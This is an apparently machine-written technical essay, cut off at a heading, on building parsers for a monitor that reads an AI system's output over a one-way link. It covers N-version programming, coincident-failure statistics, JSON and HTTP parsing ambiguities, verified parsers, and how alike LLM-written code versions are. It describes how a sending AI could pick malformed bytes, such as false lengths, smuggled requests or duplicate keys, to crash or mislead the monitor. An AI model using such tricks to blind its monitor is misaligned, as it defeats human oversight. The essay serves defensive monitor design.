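# Do language models write independent versions of a parser? Similar code, shared bugs and shared lineage

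## What several versions of a parser are for, and why their failures coincide

A parser is code that reads bytes and either turns them into structured data or rejects them. A program that monitors an artificial intelligence (AI) system needs one because it receives the system's output as a stream of bytes. The monitor can't check that output until a parser has worked out where each message begins and what each field holds.

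A one-way link, whose hardware carries data in a single direction, can protect such a monitor because it gives the sender no way to log in, issue commands or get an answer back. It does not protect the parser, because the monitor must still read what arrives and the sender chooses the bytes. Suppose a message header announces 500 bytes of content but only 20 follow. One parser might stop with an error and crash the monitor. Another might read the next 480 bytes of the stream as part of this message and lose whatever messages they held. A parser in a language without memory checks might read past the end of its buffer. A parser bug can therefore keep the monitor from recording messages or give it a false record, and the sender needs no access beyond the link to trigger it.

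A proposed safeguard is to run several parsers on the same bytes and compare the results. Each parser is a version, meaning a complete implementation of a specification, written separately from the others. *N-version programming* (Chen and Avizienis, 1978) proposed this method for software in general, modelled on the use of spare components in hardware, and N is the number of versions. Extra copies of the same program would not help, because a worn-out part fails alone, but a fault (a mistake in the code) is present in every copy and makes them all fail on the same input. The versions therefore have to differ in their faults, while sharing a specification so that their outputs are comparable. The comparison exposes the error if only one version mishandles the false length field, but if every version mishandles it in the same way, their outputs match and the monitor accepts a wrong answer.

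Some operators of safety-critical machinery adopted the idea early, and *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two systems already in use. On the Airbus A310, two programs on separate processors controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if they differed by too much. Around Gothenburg, Swedish State Railways ran two signalling programs and turned the lights red whenever they disagreed. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that Boeing decided against software diversity for its 777 because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which is itself a defence against mistakes in the requirements.

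The method was attractive because of simple arithmetic. If two versions each fail on one input in a thousand, and they fail independently, then both fail on one input in a million. By that reasoning, the individual versions need not even be very good. Knight and Leveson mention a suggestion from the time that buyers could order versions by mail from hobbyist programmers. Language models now make cheap versions far easier to get, but the arithmetic still assumes that the versions fail independently.

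### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson doubted that assumption. They thought that people who work separately on a hard problem tend to make mistakes in the same places, such as at boundary conditions. They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine to write a small anti-missile program in Pascal. It had to read simulated radar points, evaluate fifteen geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. An earlier experiment elsewhere had exposed ambiguities in the specification, so Knight and Leveson rewrote it. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and they answered questions by email so that nobody would pick up a hint in conversation.

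Each program had to pass 200 random acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson drew a fresh set for every program, because a single set would have filtered out the common faults they were looking for. Twenty-seven versions passed, nine from Virginia and eighteen from Irvine. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on one million random inputs and checked the results against a "gold" program that had already passed several million tests. This program was the oracle, the reference that decides whether an output is correct. A version failed a test if it crashed or if any of its 241 output values differed from the oracle's.

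Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. Yet two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. Given how often each version failed, independent failures would have produced about 127 such tests, a tenth of the actual number. In the preliminary analysis, every common fault appeared in versions from both universities, so being taught at the same university did not explain the shared failures.

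Extra versions can still improve reliability. Littlewood and colleagues point out that, in the same data, groups of three versions deciding by majority were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions, although some groups did worse than some single programs. Knight and Leveson wrote that their result held for one application and might not extend to others, and that the method could still be useful if nobody overestimated its benefit. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with language-model agents in place of the students and also rejected independence. However, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, cite later work by Cai and colleagues in which better training, a stable specification and a cleaner development protocol drastically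 cut the number of coincident failures. The amount of overlap can therefore vary, so it is worth measuring.

### Measuring the overlap

The analysis starts with a failure vector for each version, which records its result on each of a fixed set of tests as 1 for a failure or 0 for a pass. Two versions have a coincident failure when both fail the same test, even if their wrong answers differ. A running monitor would still detect a disagreement when the answers differ, so the dangerous coincident failures are those with identical wrong answers.

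Suppose that version $i$ fails $F_i$ of $T$ tests and version $j$ fails $F_j$. If the failures were independent, a given test would defeat both with probability $(F_i/T)(F_j/T)$, and over all $T$ tests the expected overlap would be

$$E = \frac{F_i F_j}{T}.$$

This is the independence baseline for the pair. To judge whether the observed overlap $O$ lies too far above it for chance to explain, one divides the excess by the standard deviation, the typical size of chance fluctuations around the baseline:

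$$Z = \frac{O - E}{\sqrt{E\,(1 - E/T)}}.$$

When failures are rare, the denominator is close to $\sqrt{E}$. A $Z$ near zero means that the versions' failures overlap about as much as they would by chance, and a negative $Z$ means that they overlap less. Knight and Leveson rejected independence when $Z$ was above 2.33, which would happen by chance about one time in a hundred.

For a group of versions, the calculation is the same except that the baseline comes from the probability that two or more fail on the same test. That probability is 1, minus the chance that none fails, minus the chance that exactly one does. For all 27 versions, the baseline is 127 tests, with a standard deviation of about 11. The observed count was 1,255, about 100 standard deviations higher, and Knight and Leveson report a $Z$ of 100.51.

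The group figure hides how uneven the overlap was. Their published counts for pairs with one version from each university make it possible to compute $E$ and $Z$ for particular pairs:

| Versions | Failures of each | Expected together | Observed together | $Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 22 | 1,149 and 9,656 | 11.1 | 15 | 1.2 |
| 3 and 22 | 2,297 and 9,656 | 22.2 | 52 | 6.3 |
| 3 and 20 | 2,297 and 936 | 2.15 | 325 | 220 |
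| 8 and 20 | 323 and 936 | 0.30 | 323 | 587 |

The failures of versions 6 and 22 are consistent with independence, even though version 22 had the worst record of all. Version 8 has a far better record, but pairing it with version 20 is useless because version 20 also failed in all 323 cases where version 8 failed. Someone who chose versions by their individual scores would not see this overlap.

$Z$ measures how strong the evidence against independence is, and it grows with the number of tests. At the same failure rates, four times as many tests give about twice the $Z$. The share of inputs on which both versions fail, or the ratio of observed to expected joint failures, measures the size of the problem. When the expected overlap is well below one test, as for versions 8 and 20, the bell curve behind the threshold no longer fits, so the 587 means only "far beyond chance".

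If a version never fails in testing, the expected overlap is zero and $Z$ is undefined. A clean record suggests that the version is reliable, but it is not evidence that the version would fail independently of another. Butler and Finelli similarly argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for applications that demand very high reliability, no experiment can justify the assumption that separately programmed versions fail independently.

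### The same mistake and the same failure

The failures overlap partly because some programs contain the same mistake. Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the 27 programs, and about half of the faults involved two or more programs. But programs can also fail on the same input because of different mistakes.

Four of the programmers compared the cosines of angles where the specification called for comparing the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but with limited precision they gave different results in borderline cases, which made each affected version fail between 71 and 206 times. Yet only eight tests in a million made more than one version fail because of this fault. In another case, programmers who had to test whether three points lie on a line checked for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. This made one version fail 231 times and another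 37 times, and the first version also failed on all 37 of those tests. How often a shared mistake caused failures depended on the rest of each program's algorithm.

Conversely, two versions can contain unrelated faults that the same unusual input triggers. Searching the source code for identical mistakes can therefore overstate or miss the overlap in failures, and only the failure vectors show how large it is. Visible variety in the code is not a reliable guide either. The versions ran from 327 to 1,004 lines, so they had plenty of structural diversity (difference in how the code is written), but a monitor needs failure diversity (difference in which inputs the versions fail on).

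Knight and Leveson offered two explanations for the number of shared faults. The first is that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, and the students did name very similar parts when asked what had given them the most trouble. The second is that compilers and tests may catch mistakes peculiar to one programmer but miss misconceptions that many people share. Under either explanation, programmers could produce the same faults without influencing each other.

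### Why separate work does not give independent failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had published a mathematical model of this the year before, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They treat commissioning a version as drawing one at random from a large population of versions that programmers might write from one specification. For each input $x$, let $\theta(x)$ be the proportion of the population that fails on $x$, which is also the chance that a randomly drawn version fails on it. Littlewood and colleagues call $\theta$ the difficulty function. It is 0 for an input that every version handles correctly and 0.5 for an input on which half of them fail.

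Now draw two versions, with no contact at all between their authors, and hold the input fixed. The chance that both fail on it is $\theta(x)^2$. For a given input, then, the versions really are independent. But nobody knows in advance which input will arrive, so the quantity of interest is the average of $\theta(x)^2$ over the inputs met in use, and the average of a square is never smaller than the square of the average:

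$$P(\text{both fail}) = (\text{mean of } \theta)^2 + \text{variance of } \theta.$$

The squared mean is the independence assumption's prediction. The variance, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, is the error in that prediction. It cannot be negative, and it is zero only if all inputs that occur are equally difficult. For a parser, that would mean a well-formed ten-byte message is as likely to cause a failure as one with a false length field.

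Suppose $\theta$ is 0.5 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest. A single version then fails on 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.5%, of inputs. If failures were independent, two versions would both fail on 0.005 × 0.005, or 0.0025%, of inputs. But both can fail only on the hard 1%, where each fails half the time, so they both fail on 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25%, of inputs, which is 100 times the rate under independence. In the formula, the squared mean is 0.000025 and the variance is 0.002475.

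Before we know whether the first version has failed, the second version has a 0.5% chance of failing on the incoming message. If the first version has failed, the message must be one of the hard ones. The second version's chance of failing then rises to 50%, even though the two authors exchanged no information.

Eckhardt and Lee stress that low failure rates do not justify assuming independence, because the error depends on how much $\theta$ varies. In one of their hypothetical cases, no version fails on nearly 99% of inputs, and only a tenth of the population fails on even the hardest ones. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five versions would bring the failure probability below one in a billion, but under their model it takes seventeen. When more than half of the population fails on an input, adding versions makes the vote worse, because the wrong answer becomes more likely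 to win the majority. In the 1% example, exactly half of the population fails on each hard input, so a majority vote among three or thirty-one versions still fails on 0.5% of inputs, the same rate as a single version.

Nobody can say how realistic such numbers are for a new project, because estimating $\theta$ for a single input requires testing it on many separately written versions. The model explains why independence fails and in which direction, but the size of the effect has to be measured.

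### Two development processes instead of one

Difficulty depends on the people and methods as well as on the input. A nested message that defeats most programmers who parse by hand, byte by byte, may give no trouble to those who generate a parser from a formal grammar. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model along these lines. They give each development process its own difficulty function, $\theta_A$ for process A and $\theta_B$ for process B, and draw one version from each. The chance that both fail becomes

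$$P(\text{both fail}) = (\text{mean of } \theta_A)(\text{mean of } \theta_B) + \text{covariance of } \theta_A \text{ and } \theta_B.$$

Covariance is positive when inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, which happens when inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B. The two versions then fail together less often than independent ones would.

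The earlier example can be extended to two different processes, A and B. Suppose each has its own hard 1% of inputs, where its version fails with probability 0.5, and never fails elsewhere. If the hard inputs are the same for both, both versions fail on 0.25% of inputs, as before. If half of A's hard inputs are also hard for B, the figure drops to 0.125%, which is still 50 times the independence baseline. Reaching the baseline requires that only one in a hundred of A's hard inputs be hard for B. If A and B share no hard inputs, the two versions never fail together. A moderately different process therefore reduces joint failures, but by far less than independence would.

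There is some evidence, though not much, that negative covariance can occur. Littlewood and Miller computed a positive correlation from the Knight and Leveson programs and a negative one from an experiment with deliberately planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues describe that experiment as rather contrived and see no way at present to justify assuming negative correlation in a real application. They do think it reasonable to expect that any two processes differ somewhat. If they do, a pair of versions from different processes is more reliable on average than a pair from the same one, provided that all the single versions are equally reliable. If process B produces much worse versions than A, the mixed pair may fail more often than two versions from A, even if B's failures overlap relatively little with A's. The result also applies only to systems that fail when every version fails. Littlewood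 and Miller found no simple rule of this kind for systems that need a majority among three versions.

Both models average over versions that somebody might have written, but a commissioner has particular versions, which may be better or worse than average. Littlewood and colleagues show that the formula still holds if one replaces each difficulty function with a function that is 1 on the inputs where the actual version fails and 0 elsewhere. The joint failure rate is again the product of the two versions' failure rates plus a covariance. Over a set of tests, these functions are the failure vectors, and the covariance is the excess overlap, $O - E$, divided by the number of tests. For versions 3 and 20 of the 1986 experiment, the joint failure rate is 325 per million, of which independence accounts for about 2 and covariance for 323.

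All of these rates depend on which inputs arrive and how often. Knight and Leveson drew their inputs from a random generator, and Eckhardt and Lee assume that inputs in use follow a fixed distribution. A sender that wants to mislead a monitor can send only hard inputs. In the 1% example, if the sender has found those inputs, a single parser fails half the time and a pair fails together a quarter of the time, however low the rates are over ordinary traffic. A single message can defeat both A and B unless their hard inputs are entirely separate.

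## Choosing the faults to guard against and writing the specification

Having two versions protects only against faults that one has and the other lacks. Writing the second version in another language can avoid a mistake in the first language's compiler, but it doesn't help if both authors misunderstood a rule. Whoever commissions the versions therefore has to decide which faults to guard against before deciding what to vary.

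### Five kinds of fault

A compiler sometimes translates correct source code into incorrect machine code. Such a fault usually appears only with a particular compiler and a particular way of writing the code, so using a second compiler can help, as can rewriting the source without changing its behaviour.

Memory errors are accesses outside a buffer, such as the read past its end that a false length field can cause. The choice of programming language matters most for these errors. A version in a language that checks every access may contain the same wrong calculation as a C version, but it will stop with an error where the C version may return whatever bytes lie beyond the buffer. Comparing the two then exposes the problem, whereas two C versions might both continue without an error.

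A coding slip is a mistake by someone who understood the rule. *The HTTP Garden* (Kallus, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2024) reports one in Mongoose, a web server for embedded devices. HTTP, the protocol of the web, lets a sender state the length of a message, and Mongoose did not check whether that length was negative. A negative length moved the server's reading position back to the start of the buffer, so it parsed the same request forever. Slips like this depend on how the program works, so a different algorithm or data structure can avoid them. For example, a parser that only moves forward through its input could not get into that loop.

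Different algorithms do not help, however, if they call the same unsuitable library function. HTTP can also carry a message in chunks, each preceded by its size in hexadecimal (base 16). Three Python servers, AIOHTTP, Gunicorn and Tornado, read this size with Python's standard integer function, which accepts underscores between digits, so they read the invalid size `0_ff` as 255. Apache Traffic Server, which passes requests on to other servers, read it as 0 and treated what followed as a new request. The corresponding C functions do not accept underscores, but like Python's they accept plus and minus signs and a `0x` prefix, none of which is allowed in a chunk size. A Python version and a C version could therefore share a fault that comes from their library functions.

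Some faults come from misreading a clear specification. In a discussion of how the programming language Go should handle invalid lengths in HTTP, one participant eventually conceded, "I was misinterpreting the RFC" (the standard). If that person had been writing a parser, using a different algorithm or language would not have helped, because even a well-built program can implement the wrong rule. A second reader, either a person or another model, might help, and so might worked examples that contradict the misreading.

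Finally, the specification may have a gap, in which case no version can get the answer right. If the versions handle the missing case differently, the monitor raises an alarm even though none of them has mishandled the message, and if they all handle it the same way, the monitor accepts an answer that the specification doesn't define. No kind of variation reliably helps, so the remedy is to close the gap, as Knight and Leveson tried to do when they rewrote their radar specification.

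### Galápagos: variants that provably behave alike

Language models can already produce versions that guard against compiler faults. *Galápagos* (Ron, Gaspar and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that prompts OpenAI's GPT-4o for "different but equivalent" variants of an existing C function, written in C or Go. The tool discards any variant that does not compile, alone or within the original project, or that fails the project's tests. An equivalence checker then tries to prove that each remaining variant gives the same result as the original on every input. The tool combines the original and the proven variants into one program, which runs them all and stops if their results differ.

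Ron and colleagues tried this on thirty functions from six open-source projects. The functions were 2 to 34 lines long, called no other functions and had no side effects. The model wrote ten C variants and ten Go variants of each, 600 in total. Of these, 455 compiled and passed the tests, but the checker proved only 170 equivalent, 97 in C and 73 in Go. (The paper's introduction gives a total of 234, which does not match its results.) Some of the others failed only because the checker could not handle their instructions. Others contained errors that the tests had missed. For one of these, the checker found a pair of inputs that gave a different result from the original.

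The functions closest to parsing did worst. Four of them convert between bytes and the characters of base64, a way of writing binary data as text, and the checker proved none of their 80 variants equivalent. Compilation also removed much of the variety. At the highest optimisation setting, the 170 variants proven equivalent produced only 93 distinct pieces of machine code.

To test the protection itself, Ron and colleagues took three unresolved bugs in Clang, a widely used C compiler, and a small function that triggered each one. They generated ten proven variants for two of the functions and two for the third. In all three cases the bug affected only the original, so the results differed and the program stopped instead of returning a wrong value. Because the test used only three bugs, each with a function already known to trigger it, it shows that the mechanism can work but not how often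 it would help in practice.

The same procedure gives no protection against faults in the parser's own logic, because Galápagos treats the original function as the specification. If the original accepts `0x` in a length field, every proven variant must accept it too, and the tool would discard a variant that correctly rejected it. For such faults, all the versions fail on exactly the same inputs, so a pair fails together as often as a single version fails. A better model would probably produce more variants equivalent to the original, but they would all keep its bugs.

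The sender chooses the bytes the parser reads, so mistakes in the parser's logic are likely to matter more than rare compiler bugs. To guard against logic mistakes, each code writer (the model or coding agent that writes a version) should work from the specification without seeing an existing parser. A code writer asked to rewrite a working parser in a different style could copy its mistakes, even if nobody checks that the two versions behave the same.

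### Where data formats leave room for guesses

A published standard does not settle everything either. JSON, a text format that stores data as names and values, has a short standard with many gaps. *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017) requires a parser to accept every text that fits the grammar, but also permits it to accept texts that do not. Two parsers can therefore both follow the standard and disagree about almost any malformed input.

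They can disagree about well-formed input as well. Consider a message with a duplicate name:

`{"action": "read", "action": "delete"}`

Bray writes that names "SHOULD be unique", which is weaker than a requirement, and says that software receiving duplicates behaves unpredictably. Many parsers report only the last pair, some report an error and some return every pair. Hatlen (2017) reported in *Use last-wins strategy for duplicate keys in JSON objects* that the MySQL database kept the first. A monitor that kept the first pair would record "read" while a program that kept the last pair deleted something.

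The problem was well known by then. *JSON Duplicate Keys* (Crockford, 2013) had suggested an exact rule that a parser should reject duplicates and, if it doesn't, must keep only the last. Bray's text nevertheless only describes what parsers do, and the security firm Bishop Fox calls its guidance "descriptive rather than prescriptive". Bishop Fox also found developers who deliberately used duplicate names to add comments to their data. Confusion about the rule has persisted. *RFC Errata* (Fótyék, 2025) reported it as a contradiction of ECMA-404, the other official description of JSON, and a reviewer rejected the report the next day.

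Existing parsers differ widely. The survey *Parsing JSON is a Minefield* on seriot.ch (2016) did not find two libraries with the same behaviour. The accompanying *JSON Parsing Test Suite* sorts its files into three groups: texts that a parser must accept, must reject, or may treat either way. *Parsing Gigabytes of JSON per Second* (2019) reports that the parsers gason, jsmn and ultrajson all accept `[0e+]`, where the number is missing its exponent. The paper counts this as a failure to follow the specification, but that is debatable because Bray permits parsers to accept other forms.

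In HTTP, the most dangerous disagreements are about where a message ends. A sender can give a single length in a Content-Length header or announce chunks with a Transfer-Encoding header. Some messages arrive with both. The current standard, *HTTP/1.1* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke), allows a server either to reject such a request or to follow the chunk sizes and ignore Content-Length. It adds that such a message "ought to be handled as an error", but "ought" is not one of the capitalised words, such as MUST and SHOULD, that mark formal requirements. Nottingham (2021) had asked the HTTP working group whether to strengthen this wording. Security researchers had apparently found a deployment that was open to attack even if its servers followed the specification closely.

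The attack, request smuggling, hides one request inside another by making two servers place the end of the first request at different points. *HTTP Request Synchronization Defeats Discrepancy Attacks* (2025) describes a case in which a stray semicolon makes the Transfer-Encoding header invalid. The proxy in front ignores that header and uses Content-Length, but the server behind it accepts the header despite the semicolon and reads the body in chunks.

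Kallus and colleagues found 122 parsing discrepancies among HTTP servers and proxies, and developers have fixed 68 of them. They partly blame the standard, because its formal grammar covers only what senders may produce. The rules for receivers are in ordinary prose, spread over several documents. For example, senders may not put empty items in a list, but receivers must ignore a reasonable number of them. The servers Gunicorn, Mongoose and Passenger all broke the rule for receivers in the same way, by treating ", chunked" as different from "chunked". Kallus and colleagues want a separate formal grammar for receivers, in a notation that can express length fields.

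Disagreement between parsers does the most harm when one program checks data on behalf of another. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) looks for differences between parsers of pickle, Python's format for saving objects, because security scanners read pickle files to find malicious content. It also mentions a study of fifteen URL parsers that showed how to use their differences to get past a scanner. A monitor faces the same risk if another program acts on the messages it reads. All versions of the monitor can interpret a message the same way, but differently from the program that acts on it.

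### Fixing the results and leaving the method open

If a specification is vague, models are likely to fill the gaps with the same guesses. If it doesn't cover duplicate names, for example, a model will probably do what most of the code in its training data does, or call a library that does the same. Several models may then write parsers that keep the last pair with a repeated name, even though nobody chose that behavior.

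Adding detail can cause the opposite problem if the detail prescribes a method. The HTTP standard includes a short program outline for reading chunks. It reads a size, reads that many bytes, adds the size to a running total and repeats until the size is zero. The outline doesn't check whether the size is too large for the computer to represent, although a separate paragraph requires receivers to prevent that error. Code writers who follow the outline will all produce the same loop, and any who overlook the separate paragraph will produce the same fault.

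The specification should define, for every possible sequence of bytes, whether the parser accepts it and, if so, exactly what data it outputs. It should leave the choice of algorithm, data structures and order of processing to the code writer. The six rules below do this for a hypothetical monitor that reads JSON messages, each preceded by its length.

| Input | What existing standards or parsers allow | A rule that settles it |
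|---|---|---|
| Duplicate names | Keep the first, the last or all of them, or reject | Reject |
| Large or fractional numbers | Each parser may limit range and precision | Accept only integers from $-(2^{53}-1)$ to $2^{53}-1$ |
| Invalid text encoding | Results range from different string lengths to a crash | Reject, and reject a byte order mark (an optional encoding signature) at the start |
| Trailing bytes | Ignore them, reject them or read them as another value | One value per message, and reject anything but whitespace after it |
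| Conflicting lengths | Reject, or follow one length and ignore the other | One length field, and reject if the value does not end there |
| Deep nesting | Each parser may set its own limit | Accept 32 levels and reject 33 |

The limit on numbers comes from Bray, who points out that parsers agree exactly on integers in this range. Beyond it, the usual number format cannot represent every integer, so a parser that uses it would read 9007199254740993 as 9007199254740992. If the number identifies a message, the monitor would file the record under the wrong message. Trailing bytes are also a problem in practice. *Unintuitive JSON Parsing* (2019) notes that some parsers, including its author's own, can read several JSON values in a row from the same input.

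Most of the rules reject doubtful input, because a parser that repairs a message has to guess what the sender meant. The monitor should keep the raw bytes of a rejected message and raise an alarm, so that a sender can't hide by sending messages that will be rejected. The specification also has to define where reading resumes after a rejection, since a monitor on a one-way link cannot ask for the message again. If messages have a fixed size, for example, a parser can always find the start of the next one, even after a false length field. The specification should fix the form of the output too. JSON libraries differ in whether they preserve the order of names, so the comparison could otherwise report differences that don't matter.

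Worked examples can specify behaviour without revealing a method. *The Polyglot's Dilemma* (2026) describes a set of shared tests for software drivers in about a dozen programming languages. The set grew from 7 files in 2020 to 606 files with more than 124,000 lines, and most of the drivers now run the tests through one common format. Its maintainers treat a failed test as a sign of a bug in the test, the driver or the program that runs the tests. A commissioner needs the same caution, because an example with a wrong expected result will introduce the same mistake into every version. Some tests should also stay hidden from the code writers, or the versions will all pass the tests meant to reveal their shared failures.

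Before the specification is final, a commissioner can test a draft by giving it to several models, running the resulting parsers on the same odd inputs and investigating every disagreement. Some disagreements will come from coding mistakes, but others will come from sentences in the draft that can be read two ways. Agreement is weaker evidence that the draft is clear, since the models may all have filled a gap with the same guess. Someone still has to check that the specification defines how to handle each doubtful input on the list.

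### One parser with a proof

A specification that determines every result also makes it possible to generate a single parser from it and prove that parser correct. EverParse is a set of tools that do this. The user describes a format in 3D, a language that resembles C type definitions. EverParse then generates a C parser and the mathematical conditions under which it is correct. The proof language F\* and the automatic solver Z3 check these conditions, and if any check fails, the whole process fails.

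*Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026), which uses EverParse, sets out what follows for every possible input. The parser reads only bytes inside the buffer, and it always finishes. *3DGen* (2024) adds that the generated code accepts exactly the format described. It also explains a property of the parsers in EverParse's underlying library, which relates each one to a serializer, the code that turns data $v$ back into bytes $b$:

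$$\text{parse}(\text{serialize}(v)) = v$$

$$\text{if } \text{parse}(b) = v, \text{ then } \text{serialize}(v) = b$$

The first line means that writing data and reading it back gives the same data. The second means that only one byte sequence can represent a given piece of data, so `0xff` and `ff` can't both represent the same length.

A proof has the great advantage of covering all inputs, including any that a hostile sender might pick. If the proof is sound, no input can make the parser read past the end of the buffer. A verified parser need not be slow. *Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic* (2025) presents a verified library for CBOR, a binary format, in C and in a memory-safe form of Rust. Its speed and memory use were competitive with those of common unverified libraries.

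However, the proof compares the code with a format description that someone has to write. If the person or model that writes it misreads the original document, EverParse will generate a parser with the same mistake. *3DGen*, which is about using AI to help write these descriptions, stresses that they still need an audit. A C compiler must also translate the generated code, so compiler faults remain possible, and a bug in the proof tools would affect the only parser there is. 3D is for binary formats, so a monitor that must read HTTP or JSON cannot simply adopt it.

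For a new link, where the commissioner can choose a simple binary format, a verified parser is the better starting point. It removes memory errors and most coding slips, whereas writing several versions only makes it less likely that they all fail together. Separately written versions are more useful when the format does not suit the verification tools, or as a check on the format description. For example, two code writers could translate the prose specification into 3D without seeing each other's work, and the commissioner could compare the two generated parsers on the same inputs. Any disagreement would come from how the writers read the specification, which the proof does not cover.

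## How alike the versions are when a model is simply asked again

The easiest way to get several versions is to give one model the same specification several times, in separate sessions. A model picks each word partly at random, so the programs will rarely be identical. But in Eckhardt and Lee's terms, they all come from one population, which may be narrow. If nine in ten of the parsers a model might write contain the same fault, two of them have an 81% chance of both containing it.

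### Three parsers with a shared idiom

Suppose that each message consists of its length in decimal digits, a colon and the content, as in `5:hello`. Here are three Python parsers for this format:

```python
def read_message(data):
    head, rest = data.split(b":", 1)
    size = int(head)
    return rest[:size]

def parse_frame(buf):
    prefix, payload = buf.split(b":", 1)
    n = int(prefix)
    return payload[:n]

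def next_record(stream):
    i, total = 0, 0
    while stream[i:i+1] != b":":
        total = total * 10 + int(stream[i:i+1])
        i += 1
    return stream[i+1:i+1+total]
```

The first two are the same program with different names. Each splits the message at the colon, converts the length with Python's `int` function and takes that many bytes with a slice (the square brackets). The third works through the length one digit at a time. These are their results on four inputs:

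| Input | First and second parser | Third parser | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `5:hello` | `hello` | `hello` | `hello` |
| `-2:hello` | `hel` | Error | Reject |
| `1_0:helloworld` | `helloworld` | Error | Reject |
| `500:hello` | `hello` | `hello` | Reject |

The second and third inputs exploit `int`, which also caused errors in the three Python servers in the HTTP study. The third parser avoids that fault because it converts each character separately, and a minus sign or an underscore is not a digit. But all three parsers take the content with a slice and don't check its length. If a slice specifies 500 bytes and only five exist, Python returns the five without an error. Taking an unchecked slice is an idiom, a habitual way of doing a small job. Because all three parsers use it, they all accept a false length field, even though one of them uses a different algorithm.

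Comparing the text would exaggerate the difference between the first two parsers. *Beyond Pass@k* (Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two functions that find the largest value in a list and differ in their variable names. Their similarity was 0.45 on a measure of shared words and 1.00 on JPlag, a plagiarism detector that compares the structure of programs. JPlag can still give a low score to two programs that implement the same algorithm in different ways.

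Another common method uses a neural network to turn each program into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and measures the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. In *From Theory to Practice*, Shahzad, Wilson and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, Llama and Claude write examples of insecure code and reported a similarity of 0.98 between the models' programs. Programs that do the same job can score high whatever algorithm they use, so this result doesn't necessarily mean the code was nearly identical.

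*DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, 2026) tested similarity measures on a small set of Python programs. An ordinary embedding model gave an average similarity of 0.97 to six pairs with the same behaviour but different text, such as recursive and iterative versions of one search, and 0.89 to 17 pairs with different algorithms, such as quicksort and bubble sort. After the model was trained further on about 14,000 program pairs judged by language models, the scores were 0.87 and 0.65. A method that runs both programs and compares their intermediate states separated the two kinds much better, with scores of 1.00 and 0.46, but it only works for problems whose intermediate steps can be traced. None of these methods tests for shared faults, so even a perfect measure of algorithms would group the third parser separately and miss the bug it shares with the others.

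### Fifty solutions from each of 24 models

Jangra and Muresan used their retrained embedding to compare models with human programmers. They asked each of 24 models for 50 C++ solutions to each of 1,000 programming contest problems, without mentioning variety. Two were Google's closed Gemini models, and the other 22 had openly available weights. The largest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were not included. The comparison includes only solutions that passed the benchmark's tests, of which there were 15 per problem.

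The measure of variety is the Vendi score, which is meant to give the effective number of distinct solutions in a pool. The calculation starts with a table of similarities between every pair of solutions, divided by the number of solutions. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of this table add up to 1, and the score is

$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right).$$

If the solutions fall into groups, with identical programs within each group and completely different programs across groups, each $\lambda_i$ is one group's share of the pool. Twenty-five copies of one program score 1, and 25 completely different programs score 25. Two groups of equal size score 2, but 24 copies and one exception score only 1.18, because the exception is such a small share of the pool.

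Real programs are usually partly similar, and partial differences also raise the Vendi score. Two solutions with a similarity of 0.5 score about 1.75, so a score of 14 does not mean that a pool contains 14 algorithms.

The human solutions scored 14.27 on average, and the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 4.84, or 34% of the human score. The figure in the paper's abstract is about 31% because it is based on equal numbers of solutions from each pool. Larger pools tend to score higher, and Gemini had about 43 correct solutions per problem while the human pool had about 27. When Jangra and Muresan drew equally many solutions from each, on the problems that Gemini had solved at least twice, Gemini scored 4.18 and the human pool scored 13.29.

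Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reached a higher percentage of the human score. At equal pool sizes, it scored 4.32 against 11.29 for humans, or 38%. It solved fewer problems and had fewer correct solutions to compare, which also lowered the human score, so percentages are hard to compare across models.

The human score may also slightly overstate how much programmers' solutions vary. The original collection had about 176 correct C++ submissions per problem, and the benchmark uses far fewer. One step in its construction selected submissions that were unlike each other, so the human pool may be more varied than a random sample of programmers would be. The embedding is also only moderately accurate. Given one pair of programs that a panel of six language models rated similar and another that it rated different, the embedding would rank them correctly about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

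Using a different method, an earlier study by Lee, Chon and colleagues (2025), *How Diversely Can Language Models Solve Problems?*, found a gap in the same direction. They had a small language model describe two programs separately and then decide whether they used the same algorithm, and they used these decisions to cluster the correct solutions to each contest problem. Among 25 correct solutions to introductory problems from the site AtCoder, they found about three algorithms in the human pool and about two in a model's.

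They also computed an effective number of algorithms, using the Vendi score formula but replacing $\lambda_i$ with each cluster's share of the pool. On those problems, humans scored 2.08 and GPT-4o scored 1.22, although GPT-4o solved more of them than any other model tested. These scores are much closer to the everyday meaning of "different algorithms" than a human score of 14. The scores depend on one small model's judgement, but people also find such judgements difficult. Jangra and Muresan cite Lee and colleagues' finding that agreement between human annotators fell from 0.58 to 0.25, on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement, when the two programs had less text in common.

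Separate sessions with one model mostly produce variations on a few approaches. This held across two methods and two generations of models, and for someone commissioning parsers, that consistency matters more than the size of the gap.

### Asking for something different

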